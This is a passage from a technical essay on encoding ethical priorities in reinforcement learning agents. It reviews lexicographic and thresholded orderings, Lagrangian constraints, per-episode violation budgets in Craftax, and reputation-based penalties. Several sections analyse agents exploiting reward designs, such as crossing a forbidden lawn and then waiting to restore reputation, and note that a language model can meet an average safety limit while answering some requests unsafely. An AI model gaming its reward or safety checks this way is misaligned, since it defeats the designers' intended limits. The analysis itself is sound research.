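Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn the ordering into a family of learning algorithms. The simpler kind extends Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate table of estimates for each reward and occasionally tries a random action in order to explore. Otherwise it chooses as follows:

1. It starts with all the actions available in the current state.
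2. It finds the best estimate for the highest-priority reward and discards every action whose estimate is more than a small tolerance τ below it.
3. It repeats the second step for the next reward, using only the remaining actions.
4. After the last reward, it picks at random from whatever is left.

Learned estimates are rarely exactly equal, so without the tolerance the first reward would determine almost every choice. Suppose the estimates, with the ethical one first, are (0, 1) for waiting, (−0.001, 3) for driving slowly and (−5, 8) for driving fast. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent discards driving fast and then chooses to drive slowly. With no tolerance, it waits, although the difference of 0.001 may be an error in the estimates.

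The agent updates its tables almost as in ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next state. Here, the update for a lower-priority reward considers only the actions that have passed the test for the higher-priority ones, so the agent's estimates exclude individual reward that it could get only by behaving unethically.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds a lexically optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, which a designer generally cannot know beforehand. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the shortfall on the first reward is eventually at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$.

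The second kind of algorithm trains a neural network that chooses actions directly. In principle, it first maximises the ethical reward and records the level $k$ that it achieves. It then maximises the individual reward while keeping the ethical reward above $k - \tau$. To enforce this limit, the algorithm multiplies the ethical reward by a number that increases when the ethical reward is below the limit and decreases when it is above. In practice, it works on both rewards at the same time but adjusts to the individual reward more slowly. Each update to the network is therefore a weighted sum of the updates for the two rewards, but the algorithm adjusts the ethical weight during training.

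Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with several that maximise reward subject to a safety limit. In a large grid with unsafe squares, the neural-network version of their Q-learning method was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. Their two policy methods were about as safe as two of the rival methods and earned the most reward.

Another test required an agent to drive a car through a busy junction. The agent got 10 points for reaching its destination and lost 1 point for each collision, and avoiding collisions was its first priority. No algorithm avoided collisions noticeably better than an agent acting at random, but they all learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent still improves at its second objective. But this is a bad way to fail if the first objective is ethical, because an agent that cannot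 learn to avoid collisions should probably stay parked rather than learn to drive through the junction.

### Thresholds and their failures

Thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Neufeld used for one of the Pac-Man agents, counts every reward except the last only up to a set level. This seems to meet Rawls's condition, since the agent can satisfy the higher objective and then pursue the next one.

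In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) examine where the standard algorithm, which applies the threshold to Q-learning, fails. Vamplew and other researchers had already found that it fails if the first objective gives rewards during a task and not only at the end, because the agent does not account for rewards it has already received. Suppose each violation subtracts 10 points and the designer sets the threshold at −10, intending to allow one violation. A plan with one violation meets the threshold. After committing that violation, the agent considers only future rewards, so another plan with one violation also meets the threshold, and this could continue indefinitely. The problem is serious for machine ethics because ethical penalties usually occur during a task.

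Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which occurs when the first objective gives a reward only at the end. In their maze, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid tiles that each subtract 5 points. If later rewards count in full, nearly every action looks equally good for the first objective, because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards. The agent therefore never has a reason to go there. With discounting, only the final move has the full value of the goal, so a threshold at that value prevents the agent from taking a detour around the bad tiles. A lower threshold can let the agent linger near the goal. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that if the threshold is the same in every state, the algorithm must either ignore the bad tiles or risk failing to reach the goal.

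These failures come more from the thresholds than from the priority. With a threshold, the right action can depend on what the agent has already done, and the current state may not record that. Tercan and Prabhu point out that Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the tolerance very small, which in effect restores a strict ordering.

Their own remedy adjusts the policy directly. At each update, the algorithm finds the most important objective still below its threshold and calculates a change to the policy that would improve it. If that change would harm a more important objective, the algorithm alters its direction to avoid the harm. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 out of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, only 4 out of 10 did. Both results improve on an algorithm that cannot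 solve such mazes reliably, but a method that fails in six out of ten runs on a small maze is not ready to enforce a moral priority.

### A benchmark of ranked norms

Until recently, there was no common test for agents that have to follow ranked moral rules. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The agent gets 100 points for reaching its own goal, loses 1 point per step and loses 100 if it comes to harm. A separate signal records the moral cost of its actions.

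Rosen and colleagues rank moral norms in what they call a morality chain, and the best action depends on the ranking. In one trolley scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, three people die instead. It can also push a bystander in front of the trolley, which kills the bystander and saves the five. The agent should pull the lever if avoiding personal harm ranks first, and push the bystander if minimising deaths ranks first.

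The benchmark gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 for each norm and combines the scores in a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher weight is

$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1 + \sum_{j \geq i} w_j}{\beta}$$

where β, for example 0.01, is the smallest difference in a score that the designers regard as significant. Two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. Any significant improvement on a higher norm therefore outweighs everything below it. So even a benchmark for ranked norms represents the ranking with fixed weights, which works because it ignores differences smaller than β.

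If avoiding personal harm is the top-ranked norm, doing nothing scores 0.995, pulling the lever 0.997 and pushing the bystander 0.004. This orders the actions correctly, but a difference of two lives changes the score by only 0.002, so a high average score can hide a serious failure on a lower-ranked norm.

Rosen and colleagues trained four agents. One used only the task reward, and another used the task reward minus a fixed multiple of the moral cost. The other two were trained to keep the moral cost below a limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) does this by restricting each change to the policy, and PPO-Lagrangian does it by adjusting the weight on the cost during training. The table shows four of the 14 combinations of norms and scenario they report.

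| Scenario and ranking | Fixed weight | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward only | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, fewest deaths first | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Seven-track switch, fewest deaths first | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Push or switch, personal harm first | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, personal harm first | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

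The fixed-weight agent scored highest in all 14 combinations, although it did less well in complex scenarios such as Switch7, in the table's second row. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random actions in 13 of the 14. A high score can be easy to get, since random actions earned 0.955 in the last row, probably because they seldom push anyone.

The results from Rosen and colleagues are good evidence that an agent can learn a ranking from a fixed weight in small worlds. They are little evidence on whether strict priority would work better, because the team did not test a lexicographic learner. The team notes that few researchers have benchmarked such methods.

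### The objection from risk

Suppose a delivery robot can either make deliveries worth 1,000 individual points, with a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring somebody, or stay in the depot at no risk. If an injury loses 10 ethical points, going out has an expected loss of 0.00000001 ethical points. Under strict priority, the robot stays in the depot, and it would do so even if the deliveries were worth a million points. With a weighted sum, it would go out unless the ethical weight was above 100 billion.

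Philosophers raised this problem for moral rules that allow no exceptions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Michael Smith and Frank Jackson imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If a rule forbids killing the innocent but permits killing an attacker, it is unclear what the rule requires here.

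Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the difficulty affects every theory with lexical priorities. He rejects three answers to the question of how likely a violation must be to forbid an action, including the two extremes. If any chance of a violation is enough, almost everything is forbidden. Any action might break a promise the agent has forgotten, and a court that had to be certain of guilt could never convict anyone. If only a certain violation counts, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

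The remaining option is a cut-off. Suppose it is permissible to shoot a skier whose chance of being innocent is below 10%, if enough lives are at stake. Two skiers on separate slopes each have an 8% chance of being innocent, so shooting either is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden. Huemer finds this paradoxical, since each shooting is permissible whether or not the other happens.

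A defender could apply the cut-off to the whole series of actions and say that the first shooting uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer replies that courts would then eventually have to shut down, because if each conviction carries a one-in-10,000 risk of punishing an innocent person, the total risk passes 10% after 1,054 convictions.

Limiting the risk to each individual instead does not help. In another of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by launching a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

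Huemer prefers to give every moral reason a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight $W$, one that happens with probability $p$ has weight $pW$. A weighted sum of expected rewards already treats risk this way. The weight can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, which Huemer thinks captures most of what people want from an absolute rule.

### Tolerances, tiny risks and high stakes

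One can defend strict priority by limiting it to things an agent can be sure about. A norm against throwing garbage at an occupied square concerns the agent's own action, and an agent that can see the square knows whether it is complying. Huemer discusses a similar move by philosophers who absolutely forbid intentional harm to the innocent but sometimes allow harm as a side effect. He objects that people may know what they intend without knowing whether their target is innocent. A robot has the same problem if it cannot tell from its camera whether the square is occupied.

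The tolerance in the algorithm by Skalse and colleagues is a more practical reply. Any realistic tolerance is larger than 0.00000001, so the delivery robot would treat its two options as ethically equal and go out. However, small concessions add up over many steps, which recreates the problem of the two skiers. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the ethical shortfall is a full point, a hundred times the tolerance.

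A tolerance can also make the agent's choice depend on options it does not take. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the options, with ethical value first, are A (0, 0), B (−0.8, 1) and C (−1.6, 2). The agent rules out C, because it is more than 1 point below A, and chooses B. If A becomes unavailable, C is within 1 point of the best remaining option, so the agent chooses C.

Other philosophers would ignore risks that are small enough. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Martin Smith credits him with combining two ideas: listing utilities in order of priority and ignoring risks below a certain level. The first idea improves on treating a death as infinitely bad. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between drugs that have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If death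 is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may choose any of them. With a list of utilities, the safest drug is best. The second idea lets people take everyday risks, such as driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. A 50% chance of death covers many particular ways of dying, and describing each in enough detail makes it as unlikely as one likes. If people could ignore each one separately, they could ignore the whole risk. Smith proposes to judge which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable. That may suit human judgement, but a reinforcement learning agent learns how often things happen, so the designer would have to supply a measure of abnormality separately.

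Strict priority can also give way when the stakes are high enough, a view philosophers call threshold deontology. It holds that killing one innocent person to save two or ten others is wrong, but that doing so to prevent a catastrophe may be permissible. Even Robert Nozick, whom Huemer counts among the absolutists about rights, in a footnote comes close to making this exception.

Critics usually object that any such threshold is arbitrary. If saving 1,000 people justifies killing one and saving 999 does not, then one more person makes a serious wrong permissible, and it is hard to explain why. A defender can answer that the boundary is vague, like the one between being bald and having hair, but a designer has to give the agent an exact number.

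If a fixed weight makes one killing as bad as 1,000 deaths, the best choice also changes at exactly 1,000. But under the weighted sum, the two options are almost equally good near that point, so a small mistake about the numbers does little harm. Under threshold deontology, 999 deaths do not count against the rule at all, and one more death overrides it. Threshold deontology also needs another rule to decide whether a 50% chance of saving 2,000 people is enough to override the first, whereas a weighted sum counts that chance the same as saving 1,000 for certain.

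## The case for limiting violations in each episode

Under strict priority, an agent must maximize its ethical reward before its task counts at all. Many designers prefer a less demanding approach that treats ethics as a limit on how the agent may pursue its task. An agent that stays within the limit has done all that ethics requires. For example, a driver who obeys a 50 km/h speed limit does not comply any better by slowing to 40.

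*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) gives a philosophical argument for limits. It argues that explicit moral norms should restrict what autonomous systems may decide, because these systems are not full moral agents and the view that only consequences matter is not common sense. The paper concedes that adjusting an agent's utilities might be enough for a full moral agent whose morality was entirely about consequences.

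Limits are also easier to choose in practice than penalties. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) points out that too large a penalty can stop an agent from exploring enough to learn, while too small a penalty can let it do harm. A passenger can also understand a limit of one collision in 10,000 trips, but would need to know what earns the other points to make sense of a penalty of 37 points per collision.

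With a limit, the designer also knows when to stop. The method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) only requires a model's safety score to clear a threshold, because once the model's answers are reliably safe, pushing for more safety brings little benefit and makes the model less useful on harmless requests.

However, a limit on violations does not determine what the agent does within it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares planning agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Two of the designs combined prohibitions with concern for outcomes, but only one also kept its commitment to the task its user had assigned, and the two behaved quite differently.

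### A limit on the average

The usual way to formalise a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent maximises its individual value while keeping its expected number of violations, $V_C$, within a violation budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} V_0^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^{\pi} \le d$$

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, describe the standard method of solving this problem, which introduces a price λ for each violation and turns the problem into a game:

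$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V_0^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_C^{\pi} - d)$$

One player chooses the policy and the other chooses the price. If the policy goes over budget, the second player can raise the price until the total is as low as it likes, so the first player has to stay within the budget. The price is known as a Lagrange multiplier, and this is the Lagrangian method. In practice, a program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

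$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the recent average number of violations and η is a step size. The penalty for each violation rises while this average is above the limit and falls while it is below.

While λ stays fixed, this is still a weighted sum, because the term λ$d$ is a constant and the agent maximises $V_0 - \lambda V_C$. The formula for training the policy in *SGPC* (2026) has the same form and subtracts λ times the estimated cost from the estimated reward. The designer chooses a budget, and the algorithm searches for a weight to match it.

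Suppose the agent in the first version of the Civility Game may hit its neighbour on half of its journeys. This is a strange budget, but it keeps the numbers simple. Throwing the garbage is worth 4.67 points and sparing the neighbour is worth 2.27, so the agent gains 2.4 points from each hit. If λ, the penalty for each hit, starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the agent hits its neighbour every time, exceeds the budget by 0.5, and λ rises to 0.5. λ keeps rising in this way until it reaches 2.5, which is more than the 2.4 points gained from a hit. The agent then spares its neighbour every time, λ drops to 2, and the agent starts hitting its neighbour again.

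Over many rounds, the average approaches one hit in every two journeys, as the budget requires. But at any moment the agent is either hitting its neighbour on every journey or giving up points it could have earned within the budget.

### Unstable prices

Moskovitz and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic task, in which a simulated body had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The results looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The standard guarantee covers only the average over training, so the final policy could do either. Moskovitz and colleagues reduce the swings by having each update anticipate the next, and prove that the final policy then converges in an idealised version of the problem. The change has to apply to both the policy and the weight on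 the constraint, since applying it to only one can leave both oscillating.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, had already warned that these swings make agents break the limit during training. Using a technique from control engineering, they made the update respond to the current excess of violations and how fast it is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess that the ordinary update uses. They also made the method insensitive to the relative scale of reward and cost, which addresses Vamplew and colleagues' complaint about scale in weighted sums.

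With this method, the designer no longer chooses a weight but has to make other choices. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that the results depend heavily on how fast the penalty for violations (the Lagrange multiplier) changes, so the designer still has to tune that rate. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that swings in the penalty are still common in methods that learn from stored experience. Such swings may help explain why the Lagrangian agent usually did worse than random actions in the benchmark by Rosen and colleagues.

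Waiting until the Lagrange multiplier settles and then using it as a fixed weight may not produce the right policy. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that it will the scalarisation fallacy. In the Civility Game example, the right multiplier is 2.4, at which the two policies tie. A policy that chooses between them at random would use the whole violation budget, but a fixed weight gives the agent no reason to prefer it to either of the others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the Lagrangian problem has the same best value as the original one under mild conditions, so the method can find that value without finding the right policy.

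Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy. They propose to keep adjusting the penalty for violations after training and to let the agent observe it. The penalty rises after a period with too many violations and falls after a period with few, so the agent's behaviour depends on its past violations.

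### Judging each episode by itself

A limit on the average allows a terrible episode if there are enough good ones. Singh and colleagues want to prevent this by judging each episode before averaging. Let $G$ be the pair of totals from one episode, its individual reward and its ethical reward, and let $u$ be a function that turns the pair into a single number. A designer can then maximise either of two quantities:

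$$u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

The first applies $u$ to the average episode. The second applies $u$ to every episode and averages the results, which is the per-episode criterion.

Suppose two agents each play two episodes and earn 30 points in both. Agent A commits one violation in each episode, while Agent B commits none in the first and two in the second. With a penalty of 10 points per violation, A scores 20 and 20 and B scores 30 and 10, so both average 20. With a penalty of $p$, both average $30 - p$. No weight can give one agent a higher average than the other, because the average of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each reward.

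Now suppose that an episode's points count only if it has at most one violation. A scores 30 in both episodes and averages 30, while B scores 30 and 0 and averages 15. If the designer applied the same rule after averaging, both agents would average 30 points and one violation, so both would score 30. The rule therefore has to be non-linear, and the designer has to apply it to each episode separately.

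The per-episode criterion can favour the less even record. If points counted only in episodes with no violations, A would score nothing and B would average 15, because one of B's episodes is clean.

A similar problem affects language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes "safety compensation", in which safe answers have negative costs that cancel the positive costs of unsafe ones. A model can then meet a limit on average cost while answering some requests unsafely. The paper proposes applying the limit to every pair of request and answer. In experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe answers from models that already met the average limit.

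### The Craftax experiments

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley tested the per-episode criterion in Craftax in a study that was under review in August 2026. They designed three dilemmas in which they expected unethical behaviour to raise the game score:

- In No Killing, an agent commits a violation whenever it kills a harmless creature such as a cow, a bat or a snail. These creatures are easy food, but the agent can farm plants instead.
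- In Sustainability, an agent may cut 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, an agent may kill hostile creatures that come close, but killing one from more than five tiles away is a violation.

They compared four ways of training. The first subtracted 10 points for each violation, and some versions also ended the episode at either the first or the fourth violation. The second used a weighted sum with ethical weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The third was the Lagrangian method, with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode on average.

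The fourth method applied the per-episode criterion. If an episode has $v$ violations and a game score of $R_0$, its utility is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R_0 - \rho v$$

where $k$ is the number of violations allowed, ρ is a charge for each violation, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises steeply from 0 to 1. The game score counts almost in full while the agent is within budget and hardly at all afterwards, which makes this a smooth version of a thresholded ordering. With $k = 1$ and ρ = 1, an agent with 20 points loses about 1 point for its first kill and about 21 for its second.

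A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at every step, but this utility depends on the whole episode. Singh and colleagues therefore keep running totals and reward the agent at each step with the change in $u$, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. The agent also sees the totals, because how much a kill lowers $u$ depends on how many it has already made. To check whether this extra information alone explained the results, the team also gave it to some agents trained on a weighted sum.

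The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. The team then tested each setting on about 2,400 episodes, with no penalties and no early endings. They counted every death because Craftax itself records only the first kill of each kind of creature in an episode, which would have made the worst agents look better than they were.

Without an ethical reward, the agent scored 37.1 points in No Killing and killed something in 95% of episodes. The table shows the three trained agents that the study compares most closely. The last column gives the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes.

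| Training method | Game score | Kills per step | Episodes with two or more kills | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 0.0030 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 0.0016 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The per-episode agent never killed three creatures in one episode, while the weighted-sum agent did so in 1.7% of episodes. The per-episode agent's access to its totals didn't explain the difference, because a weighted-sum agent that could also see its totals performed much like an ordinary one. It scored 32.5 and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 32.9 and 1.18 for the ordinary agent.

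The gap was wider in Sustainability. At a score of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, while the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%.

### How far the results go

All four methods reached the same trade-off frontier between average score and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, because a weighted sum can reach any point on that frontier. The advantage of the per-episode criterion has to come from how the violations are distributed across episodes.

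If a designer wants no violations at all, how violations are distributed across episodes hardly matters, because their number can't be negative and an average of zero therefore means zero in practically every episode. Every method could bring killing close to zero by giving up about 5 or 6 points of game score. The strictest weights scored about 31, as did the strict version of the per-episode agent. When the Spanish group's theorem applies and the agent finds the ethical-optimal policy, a per-episode limit of zero adds nothing. A per-episode limit becomes useful when the designer tolerates some violations or cannot prevent them all.

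The weighted sum did poorly in the table because killing still increased the agent's reward. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty of 10 subtracts only 1 point per kill. By the study's estimate, a kill earns about 2.5 points, so the agent gains about 1.5 points each time. Killing would stop increasing the reward at a weight of about 0.25, which lies between the two lowest weights the team tried.

The weighted-sum agent also killed nearly twice as often per step as the other agent, so part of its worse record in bad episodes reflects more killing in general. Singh and colleagues regard the comparison as favorable to the weighted sum because its score is slightly higher, but when two agents lie on the same frontier between score and violations, the one with the higher score commits more violations.

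The Lagrangian agent is a better match for the per-episode agent, since their scores and rates of killing are almost the same. It went over the per-episode budget in 1.3% of episodes, against 0.4% for the per-episode agent, a small but statistically clear difference. But the Lagrangian agent had been told to keep its average within half a kill per episode, which it did, and had not been told to avoid two kills in one episode.

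The per-episode guarantee does not lower the average score with a budget of one, but it does with looser budgets, contrary to what Singh and colleagues conclude. With a budget of four, the per-episode agent averaged 2.10 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, almost as many as the weighted-sum agent, but scored 33.2 to that agent's 35.3. The training method may be the cause, because its step-by-step rewards match the intended utility exactly only when future rewards are not discounted. The team found that discounting lowered the score in No Killing by about 3 points.

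The study gives two inconsistent figures for how often the per-episode agent kills something, 48% of episodes in one table and 56% in another. The first equals the Lagrangian agent's rate and the second is higher. Either way, the agent stays within its budget in 99.6% of episodes but still kills in about half of them, because the budget allows it.

The other dilemmas provide weaker evidence. In Sustainability, one training run collapsed, and the per-episode agent had little reason to use its budget because a violation earned only slightly more than the charge of 1 point. In Proportional Force, even the agent without an ethical reward almost never attacked from a distance, so there was little to restrain. The positive results therefore come from two dilemmas in one game, with three seeds each. Singh and colleagues leave a comparison with Sauté RL for future work. Sauté RL is an existing method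 that enforces a hard cap by including the remaining budget in the agent's state.

### Why the distribution might matter

Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. This is a good objection to a limit on average violations, because clean episodes lower the average and so allow more violations in others. It is a weaker objection to a weighted sum that uses only penalties. A clean episode earns no ethical reward under such a sum, so it cannot offset a violation elsewhere, although the game score can.

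The argument also doesn't show that two kills in one episode are worse than one kill in each of two episodes. The same number of creatures die, and the second death is no worse for happening soon after the first. A defender of the per-episode criterion needs a further reason to care whether violations are concentrated in one episode. One possible reason is that harms build up, as when an agent cuts down so many trees that a forest cannot recover. Another is fairness, because if each episode involves a different person, a limit per episode protects each of them from suffering most of the harm.

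For other limits, only the total matters. Singh and colleagues give the examples of power and bandwidth budgets, where using less in one episode makes up for using more in another. They recommend an ordinary limit on the average in those cases.

The strictness of a per-episode budget also depends on where episodes begin and end. A game has a natural ending, but a delivery robot may run for years. If its designer allows one violation per episode, the robot is allowed 365 violations a year when an episode is a day, but only 52 when it is a week. Choosing the length of an episode is therefore a moral decision, even though it may look technical.

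### Penalties that grow

Under a strict limit, a single additional violation can raise the penalty from slight to severe, so some designers prefer a penalty that rises gradually. Suppose an episode with $v$ violations loses $v^2$ points, so the first violation subtracts 1 point, the second 3 and the third 5. If every violation earns 2.5 points, the agent stops after one. If every violation earns 3.5, it stops after two. With a fixed penalty of 3 points per violation, the same increase in reward would take the agent from no violations to as many as it could manage.

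The squared penalty also favours Agent A over Agent B in the earlier example. A loses 1 point in each episode, for an average of 1, while B loses 0 points in one episode and 4 in the other, for an average of 2.

Other functions treat gains and losses differently. One counts a positive total $x$ as $\ln(x+1)$ and a negative total as $1 - e^{-x}$, and adds up the results across rewards. A gain of 5 counts as about 1.8 and a loss of 5 as about −147, so the agent mostly avoids doing badly on any one reward but still responds to large gains. In a small grid world where agents carried breakable bottles, agents using this function made fewer mistakes during training than agents with a thresholded ordering, and the two kinds did about equally well afterwards. The agents using this function did worse on a box-pushing puzzle, where the results depended heavily on the scale of the rewards.

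These agents applied the function to their estimates of future reward, which are already averages over possible outcomes. A curved function used this way can balance several rewards, but it doesn't score each episode separately. As with the rule for counting points, its effect depends on whether the designer applies it before or after averaging.

### Penalties that depend on the agent's record

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) makes the penalty for a violation depend on the agent's past conduct. The agent has a reputation $w$ between 0 and 1, and its task reward is multiplied by $w$ when positive and by $2 - w$ when negative. An agent with a reputation of 0 therefore gets no reward for success, and its losses are doubled.

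A serious violation reduces the reputation to 0. After each step that complies with the norms, the reputation rises by

$$\alpha\,(e^{w} - 1) + 0.001$$

up to a maximum of 1. The number α sets how quickly the agent is forgiven. At α = 10, four good steps restore a reputation from 0 to 1, and at α = 0.1 it takes 45.

HAVA applies this to two kinds of norm. It learns social norms from examples of behaviour, and the agent can break them, but doing so lowers its reputation. The designer writes the legal and safety rules. Trying to break one of these also lowers the agent's reputation, but HAVA replaces the forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Because the reputation multiplies the task reward, making that reward ten times as large also makes the reward lost to a bad reputation ten times as large, so the designer has no weight to recalculate.

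Varys and colleagues illustrate the method with a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. A social norm tells it to keep off the lawn. They compare three routes, two of which cross the lawn:

| α | Steps to recover | Shortest route | Less offensive route | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | **86** | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | **75** | 67 |
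| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | **73** | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | **67** |

On the shortest route at α = 10, the agent's reputation has recovered by the time it reaches the goal, so it gets all 100 points. At α = 5, its reputation is only 0.26 on arrival. The value of the route around the lawn is the same at every α, because an agent that complies keeps its full reputation. Varys and colleagues conclude that a designer can lower α until the compliant route is worth more and then stop. This resembles raising an ethical weight until it passes the threshold.

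But the comparison leaves out an agent that crosses the lawn and then waits. At α = 5, an agent that took the shortest route and stepped back and forth once before entering the goal would arrive with its reputation restored. By the same formulas, its value would be about 81, higher than that of any of the three routes. Even at α = 1.2, six extra steps would give it a value of about 70, still higher than that of the route around the lawn. If reputation recovers, later good conduct can offset an earlier violation within an episode, and the per-episode criterion is supposed to prevent this kind of offsetting between episodes.

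Varys and colleagues also tested HAVA on a simulated road junction, where the agent got more reward for driving faster. They tried three values of α. With the two higher values, the agent crossed in about 200 time steps, faster than the simulated human drivers, who took between 217 and 225. At α = 0.1, it took 225, and its driving did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.42). An agent with only the legal and safety rules accelerated aggressively and finished in 150 steps. An agent with only the learned norms drove through the junction without stopping.

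This is good evidence that the agent needed both kinds of norm. It is weaker evidence that the agent drove like a human, because the human drivers were generated by a traffic model, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

### Norms that take time to break

Some norms concern a sequence of events, so no single action shows whether the agent has complied. A merchant who must reach the market before sunset can break the rule by travelling too slowly, even though no particular step breaks it. An ordinary ethical reward depends only on the current state and action, so it may be unable to represent such a norm.

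*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) handles such norms with restraining bolts, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The designer writes each norm as a formula about what happens over time. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The automaton's state is part of what the agent observes, and the agent is punished whenever the automaton detects a violation. The automaton then resets so that it can detect another.

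The bolts punish violations and do not reward compliance. If an agent earned points each time it obeyed a norm, it might prolong its task to keep collecting them.

The method also handles duties that arise from breaking other duties, which Neufeld's earlier reward had trouble with. One norm can forbid the merchant to enter a dangerous area, and another can require it to hand over its goods if it enters anyway and bandits attack. Each norm has its own punishment, so an agent that breaks both is punished more than one that breaks only the first.

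In the 2025 version, the designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm finds the smallest punishments that make the agent follow the ranking. It does this by computing the convex hull, as the Spanish group's method does, and then using linear programming. The result is still a weighted sum with fixed weights, but the ethical rewards can now take different information into account.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant's first norm was to arrive before sunset, and its second, with lower priority, was to avoid dangerous areas. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. With both norms, it crossed one dangerous area to arrive on time and avoided another, even though crossing that one would have led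 to more resources.

The algorithm set the punishments at 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though avoiding dangerous areas was the less important norm. The size of a punishment depends on the norm's rank, how much the agent can gain by breaking it, and how often and how soon violations occur. Reading the weights as a measure of moral importance would therefore put the two norms in the wrong order.

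The agent keeps separate estimates for each norm, so the designer can suspend a norm without retraining the agent from the beginning. In another test, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood for the first 15 steps and could then cut some if it had none. It passed the first tree, cut wood from the second and took no more.

Adding automata multiplies the number of states, because the agent must learn what to do for every combination of its surroundings and the automata's states. Computing the two punishments in the sunset example took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with less than 256 GB of memory. Neufeld and colleagues say that the method requires a lot of computation and that tables of estimates are unsuitable for complex environments.

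## The case against any fixed weight

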